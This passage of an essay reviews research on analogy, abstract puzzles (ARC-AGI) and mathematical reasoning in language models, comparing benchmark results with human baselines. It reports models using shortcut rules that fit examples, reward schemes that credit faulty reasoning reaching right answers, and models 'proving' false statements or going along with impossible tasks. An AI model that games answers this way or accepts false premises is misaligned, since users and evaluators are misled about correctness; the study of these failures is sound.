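Now suppose a shuffled alphabet begins x y l k w b f z t n j r q a. If xyl becomes xyk, what does jrq become? The rule is the same and only *s* has changed. The letter after q in this list is a, so the answer is jra. A solver who uses the ordinary alphabet will answer jrr.

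### Letter strings in unfamiliar alphabets

*Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022), by Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu, began a long dispute. The researchers gave letter-string problems to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, and to GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model. The problems used six kinds of change, such as adding the next letter, removing a repeated letter or sorting a jumbled sequence. Harder versions also required a generalisation, for example from abcd to the doubled letters iijjkkll. GPT-3 did better than the students overall, without training on the task. It also did well at applying a relation between letters to words, as in "if abc becomes abd, what does *cold cool warm* become?"

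The ordinary alphabet appears constantly in training text, so GPT-3 might have relied on familiar sequences. Damian Hodel and Jevin West tested this in *Response* (2023) with the shuffled alphabet above and with steps of two letters instead of one. GPT-3 did badly, while people still did well.

Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, ran a larger version with about 260 people. They shuffled 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters of the alphabet, or replaced the letters with symbols. On the simplest problems, averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75.4% right, GPT-3 48.8% and GPT-4 45.2%. People did about equally well with every alphabet, but the models got worse as the alphabet became less familiar and did worst with symbols. The gap was smaller on the hardest problems because everyone did badly (people got 26.0% right and GPT-4 19.5%).

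The same study included digit matrices, three-by-three grids of numbers with one number missing. The gap was always at the bottom right in the original problems. Moving the gap to a random position cut GPT-4's accuracy from 81.0% to 47.7%, while people's accuracy rose slightly, from 71.5% to 77.1%. Replacing the digits with symbols made little difference to GPT-4's accuracy or people's.

### Whether counting was the obstacle

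Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2025) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the shuffled alphabets tested counting as well as analogy, because a model has to work out how far apart letters are in an unfamiliar list. Language models are bad at counting, so the team tested a version of GPT-4 that could write and run code.

In one problem, qahv becomes qahm and the question is what kwbf becomes. GPT-4 wrote a program to look up each letter's position, which placed v at 15 and m at 17, counting from zero. GPT-4 concluded that the last letter moves two places and ran more code to move f two places, which gave the correct answer, kwbt.

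GPT-4 solved 21.7% of the shuffled problems without code, but did about as well as people when it could use code. When the researchers told the code-writing version not to use code, its score fell to 22.5%, so the code itself must have made the difference. In the 2024 preprint, Webb and colleagues listed 50 errors on 120 problems for GPT-4 with code, so it still got only about 58% right.

About 38% of GPT-4's errors followed an alternative rule that also fitted the example, close to the 39% that Lewis and Mitchell had found in people. If xklyw becomes xylkw, for instance, the intended rule is to sort the letters into the order of the shuffled alphabet, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result.

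This is good evidence that counting was a large part of the difficulty. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models could usually name the next letter in their invented alphabets, but that is easier than judging the distance between two letters, which GPT-4 got right only 10.8% of the time. Counting explains less of the difficulty with the digit matrices. GPT-4 correctly identified the position of the gap in all nine places when Lewis and Mitchell asked, yet moving the gap still lowered its accuracy by about 33 percentage points.

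In *Can Large Language Models Generalize Analogy Solving Like Children Can?*, Stevenson, Pafford and colleagues (2026) compared models with children aged 7 to 9. Both attempted the same five problems in the Latin alphabet, the Greek alphabet and an invented list of symbols. The table gives the percentage correct.

| | Latin | Greek | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 88 | 91 | 89 |
| Children | 62 | 66 | 67 |
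| GPT-4o | 85 | 63 | 48 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 79 | 74 | 27 |
| Claude 3.5 | 68 | 62 | 46 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 60 | 39 | 14 |

The children weren't especially good at the puzzles, but they did just as well with an unfamiliar alphabet. Claude 3.5's score on the analogies fell by a third from the Latin alphabet to the symbols, yet in a separate check it could find the letters just before and after a given one about equally well in all three alphabets. Trouble following the order of an unfamiliar alphabet therefore can't fully explain the drop, at least for Claude.

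However, Stevenson and colleagues limited each answer to ten tokens, so the models could not write out their reasoning. The models also dated from 2024, before long written reasoning became common. Nobody seems to have repeated the shuffled-alphabet test on the reasoning models of 2025 and 2026. Such models improved so much on PlanBench's disguised names that the old scores are a poor guide to how they would do on this test.

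More recent work has looked inside networks instead. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) gave two small models, from the Gemma and Qwen families, letter strings in the ordinary alphabet and traced the parts of the network that process the rule. With two solved examples, both models could mostly apply "next letter". They found "previous letter" harder, and the Gemma model got the changed letter right only 23.6% of the time, although it always copied the unchanged last letter correctly. In *The Curious Case of Analogies*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) found that models solved analogies when their internal representations of the two situations lined up well, and that failures often occurred with weak or misplaced alignment. These results suggest that language models represent relations to some extent and don't only match familiar strings, though they apply some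 relations much more reliably than others.

### Chollet's grid puzzles

In 2019, François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence because a developer can produce it with enough training data. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge and the amount of practice it had. On this definition, a program that masters chess after millions of games may be less intelligent than a child who plays passably after twenty games.

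Chollet built the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), now called ARC-AGI-1, to test this. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle of this kind, the "before" grid has several coloured shapes, one above another, and the "after" grid is the same but without the top and bottom shapes. The new grid may have different shapes, colours and positions, but the solver should still remove the top and bottom shapes. Like the letter strings, this is an analogy, because the solver applies the relation between one pair of grids to another pair.

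Because each puzzle has its own rule, and some of ARC's puzzles are private, a model shouldn't be able to answer from memory. Each puzzle also has far too few examples for the sort of training that produced object detectors. Guessing doesn't work either, because every cell has to be right. With ten colours, even a 3 by 3 grid has 10⁹ possible answers, and ARC's grids go up to 30 by 30. The rules require only basic ideas about objects, numbers and simple geometry, so that machines don't do worse than people merely because they lack cultural knowledge.

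Models usually receive the puzzles as rows of digits rather than as pictures, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a colour.

For several years ARC was very hard for machines. A competition in 2024 offered $600,000 for a score above 85% on private puzzles, and the best program got about 54%. It used a language model trained on many altered copies of ARC puzzles, and trained it further on each new puzzle's examples during the test. Soon afterwards, a preview of OpenAI's o3 scored 76% on a different hidden set at a low reasoning setting and 88% at a high one. Chollet called this "a genuine breakthrough". For comparison, the average person scored 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

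ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as ARC-AGI-1 but harder puzzles. Scores on it rose from 3.0% for o3 in May 2025 to 95.0% in September 2026. The second figure comes from OpenAI's own table, but even a considerably lower score would mean that grid puzzles are no longer a clear example of something deep learning can't do.

### The intended rule or a shortcut

A model can produce a correct grid without finding the rule the puzzle's designer had in mind. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked three models to state their rules as well as produce the grids. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 easier puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside" and "same and different", and compared the models' answers with data from an earlier study of people.

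In their puzzle with the top and bottom shapes, one person's rule was to remove the top and bottom objects, and Claude Sonnet 4 gave much the same rule. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties using the numbers that stood for their colours, and remove the first two. This fitted all the examples but gave the wrong answer on the new grid. The numbers were only labels, so no one looking at the coloured picture could have come up with this rule.

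A shortcut can also give the right answer. In another puzzle, the solver should output the colour in the middle of a strip. If a strip runs red, red, green, blue, blue, green is in the middle but is also the rarest colour. Claude's rule relied on how often each colour appeared and on the order of the digits, and happened to produce the correct grid.

When the models had text input and access to Python, about 27% of o3's correct grids came with a rule that was a shortcut or wrong, as did about 27% of Gemini's and 19% of Claude's. The figure for people was about 7%, but Beger and colleagues couldn't classify another 19% or so of the rules that people gave for correct grids. If all of those were shortcuts, which is unlikely, the figure for people would be about the same as o3's. A stated rule may also differ from the process that produced the grid, although the two matched in over 90% of the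 cases that Beger's team examined.

How the puzzles were presented affected the scores far more. The table shows the percentage of correct grids on a first attempt.

| | Text | Images | Images, with Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1 | 5.6 | 29.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0 | 4.2 | 5.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2 | 5.2 | 6.9 |
| People | not tested | 73.0 | not tested |

People saw the tasks as pictures and o3 received them as text, so o3's lead doesn't come from a comparison on equal terms. The human score also depends on the scoring method. An earlier study, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023), reports 91% for people on the same benchmark, probably because its scoring allowed more than one attempt.

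When the puzzles were shown as images, the models' grid accuracy understated their grasp of the rules. Given Python, o3 stated the intended rule for 40.0% of the puzzles but produced the correct grid for 29.2%. Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% and produced the correct grid for 5.8%. The models often misjudged the number of rows and columns in a grid, in which case even the right rule gave a wrong answer. So the models of 2025 often had more trouble seeing the grid than working out the abstraction, the opposite of what Marcus's division would predict. Beger's team hasn't tested newer models, and GPT-6 Astra might do much better with images, given its scores on visual tasks.

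ConceptARC's puzzles have been public since 2023, so they may be in the training data. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) avoided this by generating 1,600 new puzzles for the same 16 concepts, with ten test grids per puzzle instead of three. They tested only open models, using text. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.5% of the grids right. It did well on puzzles about the centre of a grid (83.3%) and badly on counting (33.3%) and ordering (40.3%). No model got all ten grids right on more than 24% of the puzzles.

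The last result might seem to show that models rarely find the real rule, but small slips could explain much of it. If a model finds the rule for a share *r* of the puzzles, and then applies it correctly with probability *q* to each grid, its two scores are

$$\text{grids} = rq, \qquad \text{whole puzzles} = rq^{10}$$

With *r* = 0.71 and *q* = 0.90, these come to about 64% and 25%, close to the best results. A model could therefore find the rule in about seven out of ten puzzles and still fail most of them under the strict count. Shortcuts that work on most of the test grids but not all would produce a similar pattern, and we can't tell the two explanations apart from the scores alone.

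Mondorf and colleagues also examined how the models represent the puzzles internally. Puzzles that involved the same operation, such as moving or recolouring objects, had similar representations even when the scenes and rules were very different. The models grouped puzzles much less by the higher-level concepts the designers had in mind, such as "inside and outside". This looks like real abstraction, though not the kind the benchmark was built to test.

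### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which appeared in March 2026, replaces single puzzles with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, which is close to Chollet's idea of measuring how efficiently a system learns.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model scored 0.50%. Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored either 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness, according to ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC tests (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). A harness is the software that passes the state of the game to the model and sends back the model's moves. It also controls how much the model can remember between moves.

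With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it writes down. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had criticised this arrangement in July. The harness discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. The Provider Adapter harness keeps the reasoning between moves and summarises a long history instead of cutting off the oldest part.

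| Astra's reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The reasoning setting matters a great deal with the Standard harness and hardly at all with the other. This fits OpenAI's account, since a model that has to work out the game again on every move needs more reasoning each time. (It doesn't explain why Astra did better with no reasoning than with a little.)

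The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. On that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. But the headline gives the harness too much credit, because the harness and the model both made a large difference. When OpenAI gave Sol the same kind of memory, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, still far below Astra's.

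ARC Prize reports both results because they measure different things. The Standard harness runs every company's model the same way, and ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness is closer to how people use these models. I think the Provider Adapter result is a fair test of whether Astra can learn a new game, because human players don't forget their reasoning after every move either.

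ARC Prize says that people can solve every game, but OpenAI estimates that the average tester scored 48%. The baseline for each level is the median number of actions among the players who finished it, so about half of those players needed more, and players who gave up aren't counted. With the Provider Adapter harness and maximum reasoning, Astra needed fewer actions than the baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize, quoted in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, described this as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark".

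Astra kept track of the games in a shorthand it invented as it played. In a game with extending arms, for instance, it wrote "retract10 to2" when planning to shorten the arm with colour 10. Marcus had wanted to add symbols to neural networks from outside, but Astra is a neural network that wrote its own. The notes show how Astra recorded its plans, but not how it arrived at them.

ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is AGI. It points out that the games are small, that the same action always has the same effect, and that each game has a fixed goal, unlike most situations in the real world.

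### Abstraction, or search and practice

ARC Prize and sceptics still disagree about what the high scores on all three versions measure. ARC Prize regards Astra's result as meaningful progress towards generalisation, while sceptics suspect that much of the improvement comes from search and from practice on similar puzzles.

A model can search by proposing many rules, discarding those that don't fit the examples and applying one that does. People do something similar when a puzzle is difficult, so search by itself isn't evidence against abstraction. The kind of rules the model considers matters more. Beger's team found that people's rules were more often about objects and shapes, while the models' rules were more often about cells, rows and numbers. A rule about cells may fit every example and still fail when the same idea appears in a different form.

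Practice is a more serious concern. The hidden puzzles have new rules but a familiar format, and developers can train on unlimited ARC-style puzzles generated by several existing programs. This weakens the safeguard against memorization that Chollet built into the test. Beger's team also reports preliminary signs that models have overfitted to the standard digit coding in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. But practice alone isn't enough to do well. Two networks that Mondorf's team trained from scratch on generated puzzles got only 17.6% and 7.4% of the grids right, far below the best general-purpose models.

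Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency relative to prior experience, so by his definition practice should count against a score. ARC-AGI-3 counts the actions a player takes during the game but not the experience the player brings to it. Astra may have trained on a vast number of games and puzzles before the test, and the 99.9% score isn't adjusted for that. It isn't adjusted for the human testers' experience either, though ARC Prize recruited them from the general public and didn't select them for skill at puzzles.

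## Reasoning in language and mathematics

Marcus expected deep learning to struggle with language and reasoning because a network would learn whatever fitted its examples instead of the general rule, as his copying networks did when they failed on odd numbers. Evidence about this often mixes up three abilities: understanding how the meaning of a sentence depends on its parts, drawing conclusions that follow from known facts, and solving hard problems. A model can be much better at one than at the others.

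### Learning "jump twice" from "jump"

A person who learns a new verb, say "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". Linguists call this compositionality. Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether networks could do the same. They invented a small language called SCAN, in which 13 words combine into 20,910 commands, each with one correct sequence of actions. "Jump left", for example, means a left turn followed by a jump. A learner who has worked out the language knows rules such as

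$$t(x \text{ twice}) = t(x)\; t(x)$$

where *t*(*x*) is the sequence of actions for the command *x*.

Lake and Baroni used recurrent networks, which read a command word by word and were the standard choice for machine translation at the time. After training on a random 80% of the commands, the best network got 99.8% of the rest right. Lake and Baroni then trained networks on "jump" alone and on all the combinations of the other verbs, such as "walk twice" and "run left". The best network got only 1.2% of the new "jump" commands right. On commands that needed longer sequences of actions than any in training, the best score was 20.8%.

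The same experiment with "turn left" in place of "jump" gave 90.3% accuracy, probably because "walk left" and many other commands also include a left turn, so the networks had been trained to produce that action in many contexts. They had produced a jump only in response to a single word. This resembles Marcus's copying networks, whose last output unit never had to switch on during training. When training included 32 different combinations with "jump", accuracy on the others rose to 88.4%, so the networks could generalise but needed many more examples than the one a person needs.

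*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) replied that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Lake and Baroni conceded that a network which sees "jump" only in isolation has little evidence that jumping is the same sort of action as walking. *Rearranging the Familiar* (2018) therefore tested networks on new combinations of words that they had already seen combined with other words. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), the networks generalised considerably more in this setting but still didn't learn the rules.

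The 2017 paper had suggested a remedy called learning to learn, and Lake and Baroni published a successful version in 2023. They trained a transformer on a long series of small puzzles, each of which gave the words new meanings at random and included a few worked examples in the input. Because "jump" meant something different each time, the network couldn't store its meaning in the weights and had to infer it from the examples. The trained network made mistakes on fewer than 1% of the "jump" commands, though it still failed on longer sequences.

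This result partly supports Marcus's view. Ordinary training hadn't produced the rule, but a different kind of practice did, without symbolic machinery. Large language models may get some of the same practice from ordinary text, since every document introduces names and terms that the reader has to learn while reading. In 2022, Denny Zhou and colleagues showed an OpenAI language model 14 worked examples and had it break each SCAN command into simpler ones before answering. The model got over 99% right, even on the longer sequences.

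### Facts that work in only one direction

If Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer, then Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is Tom Cruise. Lukas Berglund, Meg Tong and colleagues found in *The Reversal Curse* (2023) that language models often fail to draw this conclusion. GPT-4 could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but could name the celebrity when given the parent only 33% of the time. When the researchers trained models on invented facts that always appeared in one order, the models could repeat the facts in that order but did no better than chance in the reverse order.

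Bayes' rule connects the two directions:

$$P(A \mid B) = \frac{P(B \mid A)\,P(A)}{P(B)}$$

A consistent reasoner who becomes more confident that *A* leads to *B* will usually also become more confident that *B* leads to *A*. A language model doesn't apply this rule to its own predictions. Training on "Tom Cruise's mother is" adjusts the weights to make her name more likely after those words, but that adjustment need not make his name more likely after hers.

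The failure concerns facts stored in the weights. When the fact was in the prompt, the models could usually reverse it, so they could draw the inference but hadn't drawn it during training. People have a milder version of the problem. Most can recite the alphabet much faster forwards than backwards.

### The irrelevant kiwis

GSM8K is a collection of school arithmetic problems that language models were solving almost perfectly by 2024. Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) suspected that some of this success came from memory. In *GSM-Symbolic*, they turned 100 of the problems into templates with blanks for the names and numbers, and filled in each template 50 times. In another version, they added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer.

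In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday and 58 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday, but five of them are smaller than average. If he picks *x* on Friday and *y* on Saturday, the total is

$$x + y + 2x = 3x + y$$

which gives 3 × 44 + 58 = 190. The size of the kiwis makes no difference. OpenAI's o1-mini and the much smaller Llama 3 8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

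| Model | Original 100 problems | New names and numbers | Two extra relevant clauses | One irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 87.0 | 79.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 93.0 | 94.5 | 89.1 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

The study's best-known finding, that changing the numbers in a problem lowers scores, is its weakest. GPT-4o's score hardly changed and o1-mini's improved. A score of 87% on 100 problems also has a standard error of over three points, and Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that the drops aren't statistically significant under a test their critics prefer. The small models did much worse on longer problems, but o1-preview did not.

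The irrelevant clause reduced accuracy far more, and it did so for every model. Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models matched patterns from their training data, where "but five of them" usually signals a subtraction. That explanation fits the kiwi problem well, but the study has no human baseline, and people make this kind of mistake too. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told 97 young schoolchildren that a ship carried 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was, and 76 of them calculated an age from the numbers. Some of the clauses are also ambiguous. One problem asks how much more 10 loaves cost than 10 muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. o1-preview left out the donated items, which is wrong according to the study's answer key but not an unreasonable reading.

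### Intermediate steps and checkable answers

Three changes since 2022 explain most of the models' later progress in mathematics. The simplest is to have the model write out its working. A transformer does a fixed amount of computation per token, so a model that has to answer immediately can carry out only a short calculation. Writing out intermediate results gives it more computation and lets it use those results in later steps. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google raised a large model's score on GSM8K from 18% to 57% just by including worked solutions in the prompt.

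Developers then began to train models to write better working. In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts the same problem several times, and a program compares each final answer with the known one. A correct attempt gets a reward *r* of 1 and an incorrect one gets 0. A common method then computes the advantage of each attempt *i*:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

where *r̄* is the average reward for that problem and σ is the standard deviation. If two of eight attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about 1.7 and each incorrect one about −0.6. Training makes the tokens in the correct attempts more likely and those in the others less likely. Nobody has to write out the steps for the model to copy. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in January 2025 that such training raised one model's score on an American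 mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%.

The models also got more time and better tools. OpenAI researchers told Scientific American that letting a model think for hours about competition problems produced surprising gains. A model that can run Python doesn't have to do long multiplication one token at a time.

Rewarding a model only for correct final answers also rewards faulty reasoning that happens to reach them. And if every training problem has an answer, this method never rewards the model for pointing out that a problem is flawed.

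### FrontierMath and Humanity's Last Exam

FrontierMath is a set of original problems that Epoch AI, a research organisation, commissioned from mathematicians. The hardest problems, in Tier 4, can take a specialist weeks. According to Epoch AI, models can run code while working on a problem, and they submit a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number. Grading covers only the answer, not the reasoning, so a program can do it.

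When FrontierMath's Tier 4 appeared in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. In September 2026, OpenAI reported 97.6% for GPT-6 Astra, or one miss in roughly 40 problems. The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch AI had corrected the set in June 2026 after finding errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Wrong answer keys can't explain most of the rise, though, because a perfect model would still have scored about 58% if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong. On the corrected set, OpenAI lists 83.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 87.8% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1.

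Humanity's Last Exam covers many more subjects. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released it in early 2025, with about 2,500 questions from specialists in fields from classics to chemistry. They had dropped questions that leading models could already answer, so the first scores were low by design, and GPT-4o scored under 3%. In OpenAI's table, Astra scored 57.2% with tools and Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%, the reverse of their order on FrontierMath. The exam probably depends more on obscure knowledge than FrontierMath does. Even a model that answered every question correctly might score well below 100%, since a 2025 review by the research organisation FutureHouse found that published evidence contradicted about 29% of the exam's answers in chemistry and biology.

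### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

Unlike test problems, open problems have no known answers to look up. In February 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Just Solved 5 of 10 ‘Impossible’ Math Problems* reported on First Proof, a set of ten unpublished research problems that eleven mathematicians had taken from their own work. OpenAI said an internal model had probably solved at least five, after first claiming six.

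The later results were much bigger. One that is easy to state concerns how close together prime numbers can be. For over a decade, mathematicians had known that infinitely many pairs of primes are at most 246 apart. Julia Stadlmann recently lowered this to 240, and OpenAI says that Astra helped to lower it to 186. (The famous twin prime conjecture would lower it to 2.)

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* describes them as 372 families of related results from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most results took the equivalent of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's thinking time. The ratio of families to problems, 9%, isn't a success rate, because one family can answer several problems and OpenAI published only the results it considered significant.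 Still, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, the model failed on thousands of problems. Near-perfect scores on FrontierMath evidently don't carry over to open problems in general.

About 42% of the main results have a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof is code that a small checking program accepts only if every step follows from the rules. This rules out logical gaps in the formal proof, but people still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intend. For example, subtracting whole numbers in Lean stops at zero by default, so 3 − 5 is 0, and a careless formal statement can be true when the intended one is false.

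The other 58% rest on ordinary written proofs. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day of releasing them. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, one sign error caused the withdrawals, and OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts to repair proofs or clarify conditions. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some to contain errors, possibly serious ones.

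OpenAI's other releases in 2026 also vary in how far anyone can check them.

| Result | What OpenAI published | State of the checks |
|---|---|---|
| Ten open problems (August) | Text and complete Lean proofs of all ten | Every formal step passes |
| Navier–Stokes problem about fluid motion (September) | Text and a Lean proof | The Lean proof doesn't match the text |
| 722 manuscripts (6 October) | Text, with Lean proofs for about 42% of main results | 3 withdrawn, 14 revised |
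| Kakeya conjecture in all dimensions (26 October) | Text | Open to outside mathematicians |
| Disproof of the exponential time hypothesis, a widely assumed limit on how fast algorithms can be (26 October) | Text and a Lean proof | Three specialists are coordinating the review |
| Existence of Yang–Mills theory, used in particle physics (26 October) | Nothing yet; the proof has 1,147 pages | Five physicists are overseeing it |

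The August row is based on SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026), and the review of the exponential time hypothesis is based on Inc. Russia. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes the study that reported the Navier–Stokes mismatch, led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a different solution from the one in the paper, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who were working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had used their data and ideas, which OpenAI denies. If they were right, the result would be weaker evidence of what the model can do by itself.

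A correct proof may also be less original than it looks. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems. According to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*, the model had found existing papers that the keeper of the problem list had missed. The August results differ because their proofs are new, but Scientific American reported that the key step in one of them joined ideas from papers of 2016 and 2019, and credited the model with patience more than with any profound leap. Andreas Thom, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". Much human mathematics also joins known ideas. SCAN was meant to show, on a vastly smaller scale, that networks couldn't combine familiar parts in new ways.

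### Questions with something wrong in them

A mathematician who receives a badly stated problem says so. Models are much less reliable at this than at solving well-stated problems.

Altered problems test whether a model stops using a familiar method when it no longer applies. In *MATH-Perturb* (2025), Kaixuan Huang and colleagues made small edits to 279 hard competition problems so that the original solutions would fail. o1-mini's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points, partly because it sometimes still used the old method.

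The right response to an underspecified problem is to say what is missing. *AbstentionBench* (2025), by Polina Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta, combined 20 question sets that include many questions with no definite answer, such as arithmetic problems missing a necessary number. Extra training in reasoning made models 24% worse on average at declining to answer, even in mathematics. One would expect this if the training problems always had answers.

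In *BrokenMath* (2025), Ivo Petrov and colleagues tested whether models accept false premises. They took problems from 2025 math competitions, changed each statement to be false but plausible, and asked models to prove the altered statements. GPT-5 did best, but it still "proved" the false statement 29% of the time.

All three studies predate the models that saturated FrontierMath, but the failure persisted in 2026, when most of the models tested on SaliTrap still usually went along with its impossible tasks. OpenAI says that Astra is better at filling routine gaps in instructions and asks questions when the answer could change the outcome. Astra's scores on these four tests would be a good way to check that claim, but nobody seems to have published them.

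These errors are hard to attribute to a lack of reasoning ability. A model that can prove a theorem can surely detect that a problem is missing a number if asked. As with the car wash question, the weakness seems to be in deciding when to check.

### Whether success depends on checkable answers

A sceptic can accept the results in mathematics and still argue that mathematics is a special case. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and in mathematics and programming a program can provide one automatically by checking the answer. No similar check exists for legal judgement, a diagnosis from an incomplete history or a decision about which research to fund. On this view, the models have mastered the fields where answers can be checked automatically, and progress elsewhere will be slow.

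Statements from OpenAI support this. In an earlier post about GPT-5.2, the company called such systems useful particularly in fields with axiomatic foundations, such as mathematics and theoretical computer science. In the interview about competition problems, an OpenAI researcher told Scientific American that the tasks people associate with AGI "won’t be easy to judge as correct or not".

OpenAI's scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra partly fit the objection. On FrontierMath Tier 4, Astra made 86% fewer errors than Sol, scoring 97.6% against 83.0%. On ExploitBench, where success means a working attack on a known software flaw, the score rose from 78.5% to 100%. On HealthBench Professional, where another model grades answers to medical questions, it rose only from 60.5% to 63.4%. But being able to check answers doesn't guarantee fast progress. Code is among the easiest things to check, yet the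 score on DeepSWE, a set of programming tasks, rose only from 72.7% to 74.1%.

Models may still be improving at medicine even if their HealthBench scores are rising slowly. Doctors disagree about what a good answer contains, so the highest achievable score may be well below 100%, and a real improvement could look small. Developers lack a reliable reward in the same fields where researchers lack a reliable test, so the objection is hard to settle.

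Research proofs are an intermediate case. A program can't check a written proof the way it checks a numerical answer, and even OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) said correctness was hard to establish without expert review. If most of the manuscripts without Lean proofs hold up, as Sutherland expects, the skill will have spread from problems with short answers to long arguments that only specialists can judge. That would weaken the objection but not refute it, because specialists who read a proof carefully nearly always come to agree on whether it is correct. Doctors and lawyers seldom agree so well about a diagnosis or a legal strategy.

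## What the cases have in common and where they differ

The table compares Marcus's verdicts from 2016–2018 with recent results for each of the eight abilities. He didn't judge small visual tasks, depth or layout separately, but his narrower claim was that deep learning had mastered only categorisation, which excludes all three.

| Ability | Critics' verdict | Best recent result | Reference | Errors that remain |
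|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding objects in a flat image | The clear success | GPT-6 Astra: 89.1 (F1) | Specialist: 78.4 | Rotated objects, unfamiliar kinds of image |
| Visual tasks people find trivial | Not mastered | Four models with *ResVision*: 71.5% on BabyVision | People: 94.1% | Losing a line at a crossing, miscounting |
| Depth and shape | Not mastered | Astra: relative depth error of 0.63 | Specialist: 0.44 | Wrong distances, blurred edges |
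| Layout of a scene | Not mastered | Astra: 89.6 on multiview questions | People: 94.1 | Incomplete or double-counted inventories |
| Common sense | Missing | Text: 76.4% on SimpleBench. Video: 57.5% on IntPhys 2 | People: 83.7% and 96.4% | Known facts not applied, impossible events not noticed |
| Planning | Missing | Gemini 3.1 Pro: 245 of 360 tasks | Best classical planner: 234 | Overlong plans, misjudging whether a robot's action worked |
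| Analogy and abstract patterns | Missing | Astra: 62.7% or 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, depending on the harness | Average tester: about 48% (OpenAI's estimate) | Shortcut rules, misread grids |
| Language and mathematics | Missing | Astra: 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | No human score on the same problems | Accepting false premises, gaps in unchecked proofs |

The rows use different measures, so they can't be ranked precisely. But deep learning systems now look at least as strong at planning, abstract games and mathematics as at object detection, and they look weak at following lines and measuring distances. Based on the critics' division, one would have expected roughly the reverse.

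### Seeing or thinking

The simplest way to tell a misread picture from bad reasoning is to replace the picture with a correct description and ask again.

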